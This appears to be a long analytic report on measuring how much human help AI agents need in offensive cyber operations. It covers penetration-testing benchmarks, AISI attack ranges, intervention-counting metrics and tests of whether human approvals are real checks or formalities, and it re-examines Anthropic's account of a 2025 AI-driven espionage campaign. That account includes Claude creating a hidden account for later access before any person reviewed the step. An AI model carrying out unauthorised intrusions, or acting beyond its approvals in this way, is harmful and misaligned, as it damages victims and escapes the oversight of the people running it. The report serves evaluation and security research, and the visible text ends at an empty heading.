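Before the first run, the testers write down what help a person may give, when, and what that person may know about the solution. In *AutoPentest*, Henke (2025) had a person review every shell command that a GPT-4o agent generated to attack three practice machines. A reviewer who knew the solution could have steered the agent by refusing commands that led elsewhere, so Henke allowed refusals only for safety reasons, such as a command aimed at the wrong machine. For comparison, a person also used ChatGPT, copying each suggested command into a terminal and pasting the output back unchanged, without adding any explanation.

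Restarts also need a rule, because a person who abandons unpromising attempts is choosing between them. Henke gave each system two hours per machine and allowed a restart only when it had completed nothing new for 20 minutes. Each system made two to four attempts per machine, and he scored the best one.

During the run, the testers log every intervention. Each entry should give the type of help, the exact words or action, whether the agent asked for it, and how long the person worked on it. Suppose a log lists two one-minute restarts, a three-minute description of a screen, and twelve minutes in which an expert read the agent's notes and named the next machine to enter. The total is four interventions and 17 minutes, but only the last intervention required hacking skill.

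A budget limits the number of interventions, the minutes of help, the types of help, or all of these. The rules should state what happens when the budget runs out. Testers can end the run and count it as a failure, or refuse further help and let the agent continue. Letting the agent continue gives a higher score if it sometimes recovers by itself.

### Ranking help by the skill it needs

The table below lists common types of help, roughly in order of the skill they need.

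| Help | What the helper has to know |
|---|---|
| Restarting a program that has hung | How to use a computer |
| Running a proposed command and returning its full output | How to use a command line |
| Describing what is on a screen | Which details might matter |
| Stopping a command that keeps failing | What failure looks like |
| Telling the agent that it has not reached its goal | How to check the result |
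| Naming the next step | Which lines of attack are promising |
| Correcting a particular mistake | How the technique works |
| Carrying out the step by hand | Everything an expert would need |

RAND's experiment with Claude Code needed only the first type of human help. People did little more than that when they gave approvals for AutoPentest and did the copying for ChatGPT, the system it was compared with. The two systems did about equally well, with AutoPentest completing 13 of 63 subtasks and ChatGPT completing 12.

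A written rule can reduce the skill an operator needs to give a type of help. Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, tested a system that depends on a person to run its commands. The operator stopped any command after 30 minutes, or earlier if its output showed a sustained pattern of failure, such as repeated connection errors. They could not stop a command just because the strategy looked poor, which would have required an expert's judgement. The operator also described the screen for steps that needed a graphical interface. These descriptions are harder to control, because someone who knows what matters may mention it first.

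### AutoPenBench

*AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) gives an early measurement of what human help can add. Each of its 33 tasks requires the agent to exploit a vulnerable machine and retrieve a hidden text. Twenty-two are exercises of the kind found in security courses, and 11 use publicly known flaws in real software. The researchers tested an unassisted and an assisted agent, both running on GPT-4o.

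In the assisted version, a person split the task into smaller ones and gave them to the agent one at a time. The agent worked on each alone, then wrote a report, which the person used to decide on the next instruction. In one example, the person gave eight instructions for a single task. Most of them set the next goal, such as finding the target or looking for a weak configuration. In one, the person told the agent to keep looking, and in another, that it had misused a particular program and should correct the mistake. The person was therefore doing much of the planning and some of the checking.

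| Tasks | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises | 6 of 22 (27%) | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| Flaws in real software | 1 of 11 (9%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| All | 7 of 33 (21%) | 21 of 33 (64%) |

On the real flaws, the unassisted agent found the target machine every time but completed reconnaissance on only 6 of the 11 tasks, because it relied on a general scan and didn't look closely enough at the application. It chose a suitable exploit for 5 of those 6 but often configured it wrongly, and it completed one task. The assisted agent got through these early stages on all 11 tasks. It exploited 9 of the flaws but ran out of steps on one of those 9.

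All 11 flaws have a ready-made exploit in a standard toolkit, which probably explains why help with the early stages was so effective. The same help might be less effective if the agent had to write the exploit itself.

The person's help may not explain the whole gain. After each small task, the assisted agent also cleared its working memory and kept only its report, which Gioacchini and colleagues think helped by removing uninformative text. Testing an unassisted agent that cleared its memory in the same way would show how much the person added.

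The amount of help also depended on the person, who could adapt each instruction to the latest report. Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges described in *PentestChain* (2026), instead has a guided mode with subtasks fixed in advance. Fixed subtasks make agents easier to compare because every agent gets the same help. Adaptive help is closer to what an attacker would do, but the same agent might score differently with another helper.

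Newer agents have scored higher on AutoPenBench without human help. *Pentest-R1* (2025) reports 24 percent for a small model trained for penetration testing. TermiAgent solved 15 of the 33 tasks, or 45 percent, according to *CyberEvolver* (2026), but this counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. *xOffense* (2025) presents an autonomous multi-agent system built on an adapted open-weight model. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) lists that system's score as 72.7 percent, or 24 tasks, more than the 21 that GPT-4o solved with a person's help.

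These scores don't form a reliable ranking. *CyberEvolver* warns that papers differ in how they define autonomy, in their budgets, and in whether they count single or repeated attempts. The improvement is easier to see in *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), which kept the same scaffold and changed the model. On a different benchmark of 104 tasks, OpenAI's standard coding agent solved 70 in each of two passes with GPT-5 and 96 in each with GPT-5.5.

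### How the rules can decide a comparison

In *APT-Agent*, Li, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) compared their unassisted system with PentestGPT, which in its original version needs a person to run its commands. Both used GPT-4o to attack seven services on an old practice machine, ten times each. APT-Agent succeeded in 59 of 70 runs (84 percent) and PentestGPT in 13 (19 percent). The person could copy and paste for PentestGPT and write simple prompts that followed its feedback, but could not contribute expert knowledge. Li and colleagues counted any run that needed more than three interventions as a failure.

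Li and colleagues don't specify whether copying a command counted as an intervention, so it is unclear how harsh this limit was. APT-Agent's runs took between 4.6 and 17.3 rounds on average, depending on the service, and each round involved executing a command. APT-Agent was allowed 30 rounds per stage. If PentestGPT needed about as many commands and every copy counted, most of its runs would have failed however good its suggestions were. If only the written prompts counted, the 19 percent figure is much better evidence that PentestGPT was weak.

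The intervention rule doesn't affect the comparison with Script Kiddie, another unassisted system. Script Kiddie succeeded in 34 of the 70 runs, or 49 percent, compared with 84 percent for APT-Agent, so APT-Agent was probably the better design for this machine. However, APT-Agent did have some help, because the researchers supplied a short list containing the right password for services that required guessing one.

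Lovelace and colleagues compared the same older kind of PentestGPT with a newer version that runs its own commands. The older system used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and the newer one used Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows how many trials each completed on three practice machines.

| Target | Older system, with an operator | Newer system, autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Metasploitable 2 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
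| Bob | 0 of 1, after 7 of 14 subtasks | 3 of 3 |
| Tr0ll | 0 of 2, after 9 and 7 of 14 subtasks | 3 of 3 |

These results don't show that removing the person made the system better, because the model, the scaffold, the memory system and the operator's role all changed together. Lovelace and colleagues therefore decline to name a single cause. They propose running several models in the same autonomous system, which would isolate the effect of the model. Running each model in both systems would also show how much the scaffold contributed. All three machines have published solutions, which either model may have seen in training.

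The rules barred the operator from suggesting the next step, which was the help the older system seemed to need most. In all three failed trials, the system had found useful evidence but kept varying an approach that didn't work, in one case for about ten rounds, and the operator had to keep running its commands. Allowing such suggestions, as AutoPenBench does, might have rescued some of these trials.

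The newer system can also get stuck. In three exploratory trials with Claude Opus 5 on a longer fourth target, it used its full budget of 60 decisions each time without gaining access. It kept dividing the same parts of the target into smaller investigations, and two of the trials ended with no exploitation task on record.

The perfect scores in the table also depend on which trials counted. Lovelace and colleagues left out trials that ended because of crashes, refusals by the model's provider, or a budget that ran out while the agent was still making progress. That is reasonable for measuring how well the agents reason, but an estimate of how often an attacker would succeed would have to include those trials.

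### Task completion under *k* interventions

A limit of three interventions produces only one score, and a limit of one or ten might produce a very different one. Kolluri and colleagues define a measure that covers every limit. The task completion rate under *k* interventions, or TCR@*k*, is the share of tasks that an agent completes with no more than *k* interventions per task:

TCR@*k* = tasks completed with at most *k* interventions / all tasks attempted

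TCR@0 is the success rate without help, and TCR@∞ is the rate when the person may intervene any number of times.

Kolluri and colleagues developed the measure for the security of general agents, which handle tasks such as email and banking and may encounter malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. They count an intervention whenever a security policy can't clear an action automatically, and they assume that the person approves the action. In a test of intrusions, *k* can include other types of help, as long as the report lists them.

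Suppose testers give two invented agents the same 20 tasks and allow up to ten interventions on each.

| Interventions allowed per task (*k*) | Agent A completes | Agent B completes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| 1 | 6 of 20 (30%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| 3 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| 10 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

Agent B is far better alone, but Agent A overtakes it with enough help. Publishing only the *k* = 0 scores would therefore put B first, and publishing only the *k* = 10 scores would put A first. A group with an expert available throughout might prefer A, while a group that wants to leave many intrusions running unattended would prefer B.

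The shape of each curve also shows how the agent depends on help. Agent A gains 30 points between three and ten interventions, so it needs someone to guide it through many of its tasks. Agent B gains 10 points from the first intervention and only 10 more from the next nine. Fixing most of its remaining failures would probably take a different kind of help or a better model.

Li and colleagues in effect compared one system's TCR@0 with another's TCR@3. AutoPenBench's 21 and 64 percent are closer to the two ends of a curve, but they don't show how many instructions it takes to move between them. Agents with similar completion rates can also need very different numbers of approvals. In Kolluri and colleagues' own results, two agents completed 76 and 73 percent of tasks with unlimited approvals, but the first needed about 37 approvals for its successful tasks and the second only 19.

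Testers can calculate a whole curve from one set of runs with a high limit on interventions, by counting how many each successful run used. However, a person allowed ten interventions may use several on minor problems, whereas a person allowed only three would probably save them until the agent was stuck. The calculated value for *k* = 3 may therefore be too low. Testers could measure the difference with a separate set of runs limited to three interventions.

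TCR@*k* is easy to confuse with pass@*k*, which Peng and colleagues describe as the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in *k* independent attempts. The two measures overlap if restarting the whole run counts as an intervention, because restarts alone can raise TCR@*k* even when nobody has told the agent anything useful. Testers can avoid this by plotting one curve for restarts and another for help that requires skill.

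### Telling a real approval from a formality

Testers should count approvals separately from other help because an approval lets the agent proceed without telling it how. Otherwise, an agent whose operator insisted on approving every command would seem to need a lot of guidance. A refusal gives the agent some information, though Henke's system limited this by sending only a generic message. An edited command is a correction, so the log should record it as one.

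Approval times and refusals, which the record of an intrusion should already include, help show whether the person really checked each proposal. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* uses both and adds the edit rate, which is how often the person changed a proposal. The table compares two invented reviewers.

| Sign | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per proposal | 3 seconds | 50 seconds |
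| Edit rate | 0 of 200 (0%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| Rejection rate | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |

The first reviewer probably approved most proposals without much thought, but none of the three signs proves it. Three seconds may be enough to check a short, familiar command, but not a 40-line script. A long approval time may only mean the person was away. A low rejection rate may reflect rules that allow few reasons to refuse. Henke reports that refusals were very rare in his experiments, where the reviewer could refuse only on safety grounds.

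What the person could see also matters. Someone who approved a command without seeing which machine or file it would affect could not have judged it properly, however long they took. Reviewers may also develop what Kolluri and colleagues call "confirmation fatigue", in which people who receive frequent requests start approving them without careful thought. Comparing the first 50 approvals in a run with the last 50 could reveal this, while an average over the whole run might not.

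Testers can test the reviewer more directly by occasionally inserting a proposal that looks like the agent's own but contains a serious error, such as naming a machine outside the agreed test. The system blocks the action even if the reviewer approves it, so the mistake does no harm. The reviewer's catch rate is the share of planted errors they stop. If the first reviewer catches 2 of 20 and the second catches 17, their catch rates are 10 and 85 percent.

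The planted errors have to resemble mistakes the agent might make. If they are too obvious, even a careless reviewer will catch them, and the test will overstate how well the reviewer checks ordinary proposals. The testers should also keep the planted proposals out of the agent's notes, where they could affect its later choices, and out of the count of interventions.

Nobody has yet established what catch rate or approval time separates a real check from a formality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* says such thresholds still need validation in the field, and leaves open whether these tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations. An investigator of a past intrusion can't plant errors, and has to judge the approvals from their timing, edits and refusals, if the log recorded them.

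## Withdrawing the human to see whether the help was needed

In the invented intrusion, a person did 4 of the 16 hours of movement inside the network by hand, and the log doesn't show why. The agent may have been stuck and needed help. The person may have worried that the agent would alert the victim and preferred to do a delicate stretch themselves. Or they may have done that part out of habit, without trying the agent first. All three explanations fit the log and the 80 percent share of expert-equivalent effort, but they imply very different things about what the AI could have done alone.

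### Removing one role at a time

To test whether the human help was needed, testers can rebuild the operation on a practice network and run it several times with every human role in place. They then remove one role, repeat the runs, and restore that role before removing the next. In the final set of runs, people give only the starting instruction. Unlike phase tests with expert inputs, which measure what experts could add, this test removes help that people actually gave.

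How testers remove the person depends on what the person did. If the person approved the agent's proposals, software can approve them all automatically. If the person chose which files to take, the agent chooses instead. If the person corrected the agent or took over a step, the testers let the agent continue alone. Testers usually still choose the target, because a test has to point the agent at something. They should tell the agent beforehand that nobody will answer questions. Otherwise it may stop and wait for a reply, and the testers could mistake the wait for a lack of skill.

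Suppose the person in the invented intrusion took over to correct the agent, which kept returning to a dead end. The testers run each arrangement 20 times and get these invented results.

| Arrangement | Completed intrusions | AI's share of expert hours when completed |
|---|---|---|
| All human roles kept | 18 of 20 | 80% |
| Nobody approves the break-in | 18 of 20 | 80% |
| AI chooses the files | 15 of 20 | 84% |
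| Nobody corrects the movement | 0 of 20 | None completed |
| Nobody helps after choosing the target | 0 of 20 | None completed |

Removing the approval made no difference, so the person was approving out of caution or habit. The drop from 18 to 15 when the AI chose the files could easily be chance. Without the correction, however, the AI completed none, even though it had carried out 80 percent of the original operation. The person's 4 hours were only 8 percent of the work, but every success depended on them. If the AI had completed 17 of 20 without the correction, the original record would have been the same, including the 80 percent figure.

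An agent that fails all 20 runs without human help might still be able to succeed alone. If its chance of success were 10 percent per run, it would fail all 20 about 12 percent of the time, and a 10 percent success rate might be enough for an attacker who can easily retry.

The final arrangement is necessary because one human role can make up for the absence of another. A careless break-in might not harm the operation if someone later repairs the damage during the movement phase. Removing only the approval would then make the approval look useless, although the operation would fail if the repair were removed too. With three removable roles, this design takes five arrangements instead of the eight needed to test every combination.

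Some evidence suggests that correcting errors is the human role agents can least do without. The AI security company Irregular builds tests around whole attack scenarios. Its *CyScenarioBench* describes models that commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in sequence or fix errors they caused themselves. A person who steps in occasionally to fix such errors does little of the work, but the operation may fail without them.

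### AISI's two ranges

AISI's cyber ranges correspond to the last row of the table. An agent is given a goal and access to a simulated network, and nobody helps it after that. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on two of these ranges. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, from reconnaissance inside the network to complete takeover. "Cooling Tower" is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery.

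With 10 million tokens per run, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent. Each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps, and AISI found no plateau.

Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps at 100 million tokens, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. Its results therefore roughly follow the line

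steps = 9.8 + 6.2 × log₁₀(tokens / 10 million)

On this line, doubling the budget adds just under 2 steps, so completing the other 16 would take a budget nearly 400 times larger, or about 38 billion tokens. AISI puts the price of 100 million tokens with this model at roughly 85 dollars, so one such run would cost about 32,000 dollars. The line may not extend that far, because a single step that the model can't do would stop it at any budget. A better model, Claude Mythos Preview, was announced in April and became the first to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens.

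Agents made much less progress on the industrial range. The most recent of the seven models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps, and the best run reached 3. Mythos Preview didn't complete this range in April either, but AISI notes that it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. A newer version completed the range in May.

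Testers can't always tell why an agent stopped. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the corporate attack and then stalled. AISI notes that such a stall could mean the model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or couldn't sustain a long plan. Testers could learn more by briefly bringing back a human expert to do step 12. If the agent then continues to step 20, it probably lacked one skill. If it stalls again at an easy step, the problem is more likely to be planning.

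### Why 22 of 32 steps is not 69 percent of an operation

The best single run by the original seven models completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69 percent. AISI estimated that those steps would take an expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43 percent of the time. That is an average of about 16 minutes for each completed step and 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten.

AISI has since estimated that the whole attack would take an expert 20 hours. If the extra time is spread evenly over the steps, the run still covers 43 percent of the work. If all the extra time belongs to the ten steps the agent never completed, the run covers only 30 percent. Both percentages exclude choosing the target and gaining initial access, which together took 16 of the 50 expert hours in the invented intrusion.

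A more basic difference is that steps completed on a range show how far an agent got alone, while an autonomy share shows how an agent and people divided an operation. On a range, nobody does the part that the agent leaves undone. If the agent can't do step 23, for example, the attempt ends after step 22.

| Arrangement | Steps done by the AI | AI's share of completed steps | Attack completed? |
|---|---|---|---|
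| Nobody helps | 22 of 22 | 100% | No |
| An expert does all the remaining steps | 22 of 32 | 69% | Yes |
| An expert does step 23 and the AI does the rest | 31 of 32 | 97% | Yes |

The 69 percent figure is right only in the second arrangement, where the expert never hands the work back. An agent that gets stuck on one step in a chain can't show that it could do the later ones, so a range score can greatly understate how much the AI would do in a team. The score can also make an agent look close to succeeding when it has no chance of finishing alone.

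Averages also hide this. The table shows results on the corporate network with up to 100 million tokens per run. The last two rows come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Model | Average steps | Runs that completed all 32 |
|---|---|---|
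| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Best US models as of July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Three of Mythos Preview's ten runs reached step 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, and the overall average of 22 doesn't show where a typical run stopped. Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3 differ by one step on average, but only Kimi K3 ever took over the network. The best US models completed 89 percent of the steps on average but failed to finish 3 or 4 of every 10 attacks. An attacker might find something worth stealing in an unfinished run, so a good report gives both the average and the number of complete runs.

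### The latest results

AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no route planted for the agent to find, and its security controls are stronger. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe how the public versions behave.

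Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the typical times and costs.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in Constantin's title refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took about a third of the median time and cost an estimated 50 dollars. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

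GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is informative because the model nearly completed the older test, The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. It failed on a better-protected network without a planted route, although AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

The Astra models also did work that people had done in some earlier tests. AISI saw them form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. With Incalmo, experts had built the tools in advance.

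AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's judgement that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. One criterion is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Under this criterion, a person's only role is to choose the goal.

The test doesn't cover the whole of such an attack. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news article about the test, a misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login credentials, but AISI treats them as having started with a foothold inside the network. Their successes are therefore strong evidence about the phases after initial access and much weaker evidence about getting in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

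Another evaluator's results suggest that the perfect score depends partly on the range. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes tasks involving current off-the-shelf software and hardware, again without a planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy tasks and 30 percent of the medium ones, compared with 14 and 15 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An operation that depended on one of the medium tasks would still usually need a person or further attempts.

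### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and agents are not penalized for setting off alerts. Zero Energy has automated security controls, but no security team watches the network and responds. Its network is also smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 notes that this gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through. The models had no internet access during the test, which might have made their work harder.

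The lack of defenders matters most when testing whether people are needed. A person might have to decide whether to pause the attack after an alert, or recognise that the defenders have planted a trap. An agent faces neither task in a range where nobody responds, so the test can't show whether removing the person would hurt the attack. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added AI defenders to two networks, as described earlier, Opus 4.6 went from capturing most of the flags to capturing none.

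*AgentCyberRange*, a benchmark from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab that includes defences on individual machines, reported in June 2026 that agents could alter their attack code to get past some of these defences but left warning signs. The agents also had trouble with long chains of steps after breaking in, and their results varied greatly from run to run. These findings predate the Astra models, and the Zero Energy results have since made the doubts about long chains out of date. But those results don't show whether the newer models could stay hidden, because nobody on that range was looking for them.

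AISI describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do, since other prompts or larger budgets might improve them. This is true of the models' ability on this range, but not of real attacks, where an active defence could lower their success rate.

### How much skill the remaining help required

An autonomy share also leaves out how much skill the human part needs, which affects how many attacks a group can run. In the earlier example, a group has 400 skilled hours a week and each intrusion takes 100 hours of work. If AI does 90 percent of that work, people must do the other 10 hours, and the group can run 40 intrusions a week. If untrained helpers can do 9 of those 10 hours, the AI's share is still 90 percent, but each intrusion needs only 1 skilled hour and the group can run 400 a week. It would also need 3,600 hours of untrained labour, which is much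 easier to find than skilled labour.

Testers can measure how much skill the help requires by replacing the helper with a less skilled one before removing the role entirely. In the invented intrusion, they could have an expert correct the agent in one set of runs and a novice in another, limiting both to the same number of minutes. If the agent completes 18 of 20 intrusions with the expert and 17 with the novice, it needs someone's attention but no expertise. If it completes only 2 with the novice, the operation still depends on a skilled person, even if that person works only briefly.

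RAND's agent experiment comes close to the novice version of this test. Sperisen and colleagues ran Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6, and the agent solved every challenge with human help only when a process hung. An ordinary timer that restarts hung programs could probably do that job instead of a person.

In RAND's earlier trial, even technically trained people using chatbots based on August 2025 models almost never finished the harder challenges. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve them. They acknowledge that installing it may still put some people off, but a chatbot can help with that too.

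This comparison shows that the need for skill on these tasks fell sharply between the two studies, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing people, because the models and the software around them changed too. To separate these effects, RAND could give some novices and experts a new model as a chatbot, give others the same model as an agent, and also run the agent with nobody present.

Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had made earlier on the same system, which saved time and money. The earlier model had in effect supplied material in advance, so at least one result was easier to achieve than it would have been in a fresh attempt. Testers can prevent this by rebuilding the system before every run. Real attackers may benefit in the same way if a victim hasn't fully cleaned up after a previous break-in.

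Money can also replace some skill. A larger token budget improves an agent's results, and AISI stresses that an operator needs no particular technical sophistication to raise it. Outside the laboratory, Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who often gave the agent vague instructions and left it to fill in the gaps.

RAND's challenges were passive systems with known weaknesses, so they don't test the judgement an operator might need when a defender responds. Sperisen and colleagues call for evaluations with active defenders for this reason, but warn that these cost much more to build and that the results will depend on how good the defenders are. A test of whether a novice can replace an expert would have to use equally skilled defenders in the novice and expert runs. Otherwise, weaker defenders in the novice runs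 could make it look as if the agent no longer needed the expert.

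## Checking the claim that AI did 80 to 90 percent of a 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it calls GTG-1002 was using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. The company said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

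The attackers' scaffold connected Claude to standard security tools and let several agents work at once. Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases.

| Phase | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the targets and entered them into the scaffold |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets in parallel and looked for weak points | Gave the starting direction |
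| 3. Finding and testing vulnerabilities | Wrote attack code, tested it and reported the results | Reviewed the findings and approved exploitation |
| 4. Collecting credentials and moving through the network | Found passwords and keys, worked out what they opened and chose systems to try | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
| 5. Data collection | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to exfiltrate |
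| 6. Documentation and handoff | Kept records throughout the campaign | Apparently passed access on to other teams |

People made three main decisions: whether to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials to go further into a network, and what data to take and keep. In a shorter summary, Anthropic estimates "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". Adding the choice of target and the authorisations for sensitive systems to the three main decisions gives five.

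The estimate of four to six human decisions per campaign is probably for each target, because the full account says a campaign begins when an operator enters a target. Thirty targets would then involve up to 120 to 180 human decisions, although most attempts failed and probably ended before the later decisions. *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Lee's article for the security training organisation SANS, instead describes four to six interventions in the entire operation.

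The AI also did more before some of these approvals than their names suggest. In Anthropic's example of phase 3, Claude built its attack code and checked that it would work on the target before a person approved exploitation. In the example of phase 5, Claude created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results before anyone reviewed what to exfiltrate. Unless the operators' instructions called for the hidden account, the AI made that committing decision itself.

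### How Anthropic reached the figure

Anthropic estimates that AI executed 80 to 90 percent of "all tactical work" independently, and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". The two percentages seem to be shares of different totals, even though they add up to 100. Tactical work presumably excludes strategic choices such as whom to attack, while total effort should include them. Anthropic defines neither term and doesn't publish the numerator or denominator of either percentage.

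What the figure was a percentage of changed again as others, and even Anthropic, repeated it. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, testified to Congress in December 2025, and the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) includes his spoken and written statements. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* and a SecureWorld news article, *Anthropic* (2025), cite the figure.

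| Where the figure appears | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, full account | "all tactical work" |
| Anthropic, summary | "the campaign" |
| Graham, written testimony | "campaign tasks" |
| Graham, spoken testimony | "the work that previously required humans to do" |
| Bengio and colleagues | "the effort involved in an intrusion" |
| SecureWorld | "the intrusion lifecycle" |

A share of tasks resembles a count of actions. A share of the work people used to do is closer to expert-equivalent effort, but it leaves out new work the AI created, such as checking the AI's claims. A share of the lifecycle sounds like a count of phases.

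Anthropic inferred the 80 to 90 percent figure from the campaign's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. At the campaign's peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. The summary originally gave the rate as thousands per second. Anthropic corrected this the next day, but Lee repeated the original number after the December hearing.

Even at the corrected rate, a person could not have typed every request. But an ordinary script can also send several requests a second, so the speed is evidence of automation and only weak evidence of autonomy. Anthropic also says Claude took in far more data than it wrote, which suggests it was analysing stolen material instead of writing explanations for a person. That supports entering "AI" under analysis, but it doesn't show who decided what to do next.

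The published account is ambiguous on that point. In one passage, Claude orchestrates the attack by splitting it into tasks for other Claude agents. In another, Claude performs specific technical actions while the scaffold's logic tracks progress and moves the attack from phase to phase. If the second description is more accurate, some of the planning belongs under "prepared material", as it did with Incalmo.

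A simple count of requests probably didn't produce the 80 to 90 percent figure. If people had sent 6 approvals and the AI had made 2,000 requests, the AI's share would be 99.7 percent. People would have had to send more than 200 messages to lower that share to 90 percent. The estimate therefore probably involved some weighting or judgement that Anthropic has not explained.

### Recalculating from the two worked examples

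Anthropic gives times for two sequences of work, which allow a rough check of the 80 to 90 percent claim. The first runs from scanning a target to exploring its network after the break-in, and the second covers extracting a database.

| Sequence | AI's time | Human time | Human share | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 0.8–14% | 86–99% |
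| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1.4–14% | 86–99% |

In the first sequence, the human share ranges from about 0.8 percent, with the shortest review (2 minutes) and the longest run (240 minutes), to about 14 percent, with the longest review (10 minutes) and the shortest run (60 minutes). If longer runs needed longer reviews, the human share would be only about 3 to 4 percent in the first sequence and 4 to 5 percent in the second.

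On this base, Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 percent looks too low for the AI's share. The human share in the examples is below the company's estimate of 10 to 20 percent except near the top of the range, so the estimate probably includes human work that the examples leave out, or uses a different base.

The missing human work may be small, between 13 minutes and 2 hours for each target. The two sequences together take 7 minutes of human time and 3 hours of AI time at the low end, and 30 minutes and 10 hours at the high end. For people to account for 10 to 20 percent of the total time, they would have to work 20 to 45 minutes at the low end and 67 to 150 minutes at the high end.

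Choosing the target could account for some of that gap, as could approving the use of credentials, which neither example includes. Checking results could account for much of it, since Graham testified that false results forced operators to spend more time validating the AI's claims. People also had to make sure the supporting systems worked, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Anthropic may also have given skilled work more weight than its share of the time.

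The 10 to 20 percent of the work left to people probably doesn't include building the scaffold. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part of the system and that it was "human intensive". Two hours of human work on each of 30 targets comes to 60 hours, less than two weeks' work for one person. If the scaffold took longer than that to build, most of the human labour, measured in time, was outside the 10 to 20 percent.

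Counting the time people spent building the scaffold could lower the AI's share. Suppose, using invented numbers, that for each target the AI did work that would take an expert 40 hours and people did work that would take 5. The AI's share is 40 of 45 hours, or 89 percent. If people spent 300 hours building the scaffold and the group used it on 30 targets, that adds 10 human hours per target, and the AI's share drops to 73 percent.

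The group's working hours are another reason to doubt that people were needed for only a few minutes at a time. Klein said that usage logs showed activity mostly from 9am to 6pm and none at weekends, and Graham mentioned lunch breaks. An agent that can work for several hours without a person should be able to continue through lunch, and often into the evening. The pauses suggest that either operators watched the runs more closely than the examples indicate or the reported hours cover only when operators sent instructions, and Anthropic doesn't specify which.

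### How many intrusions one operator could run

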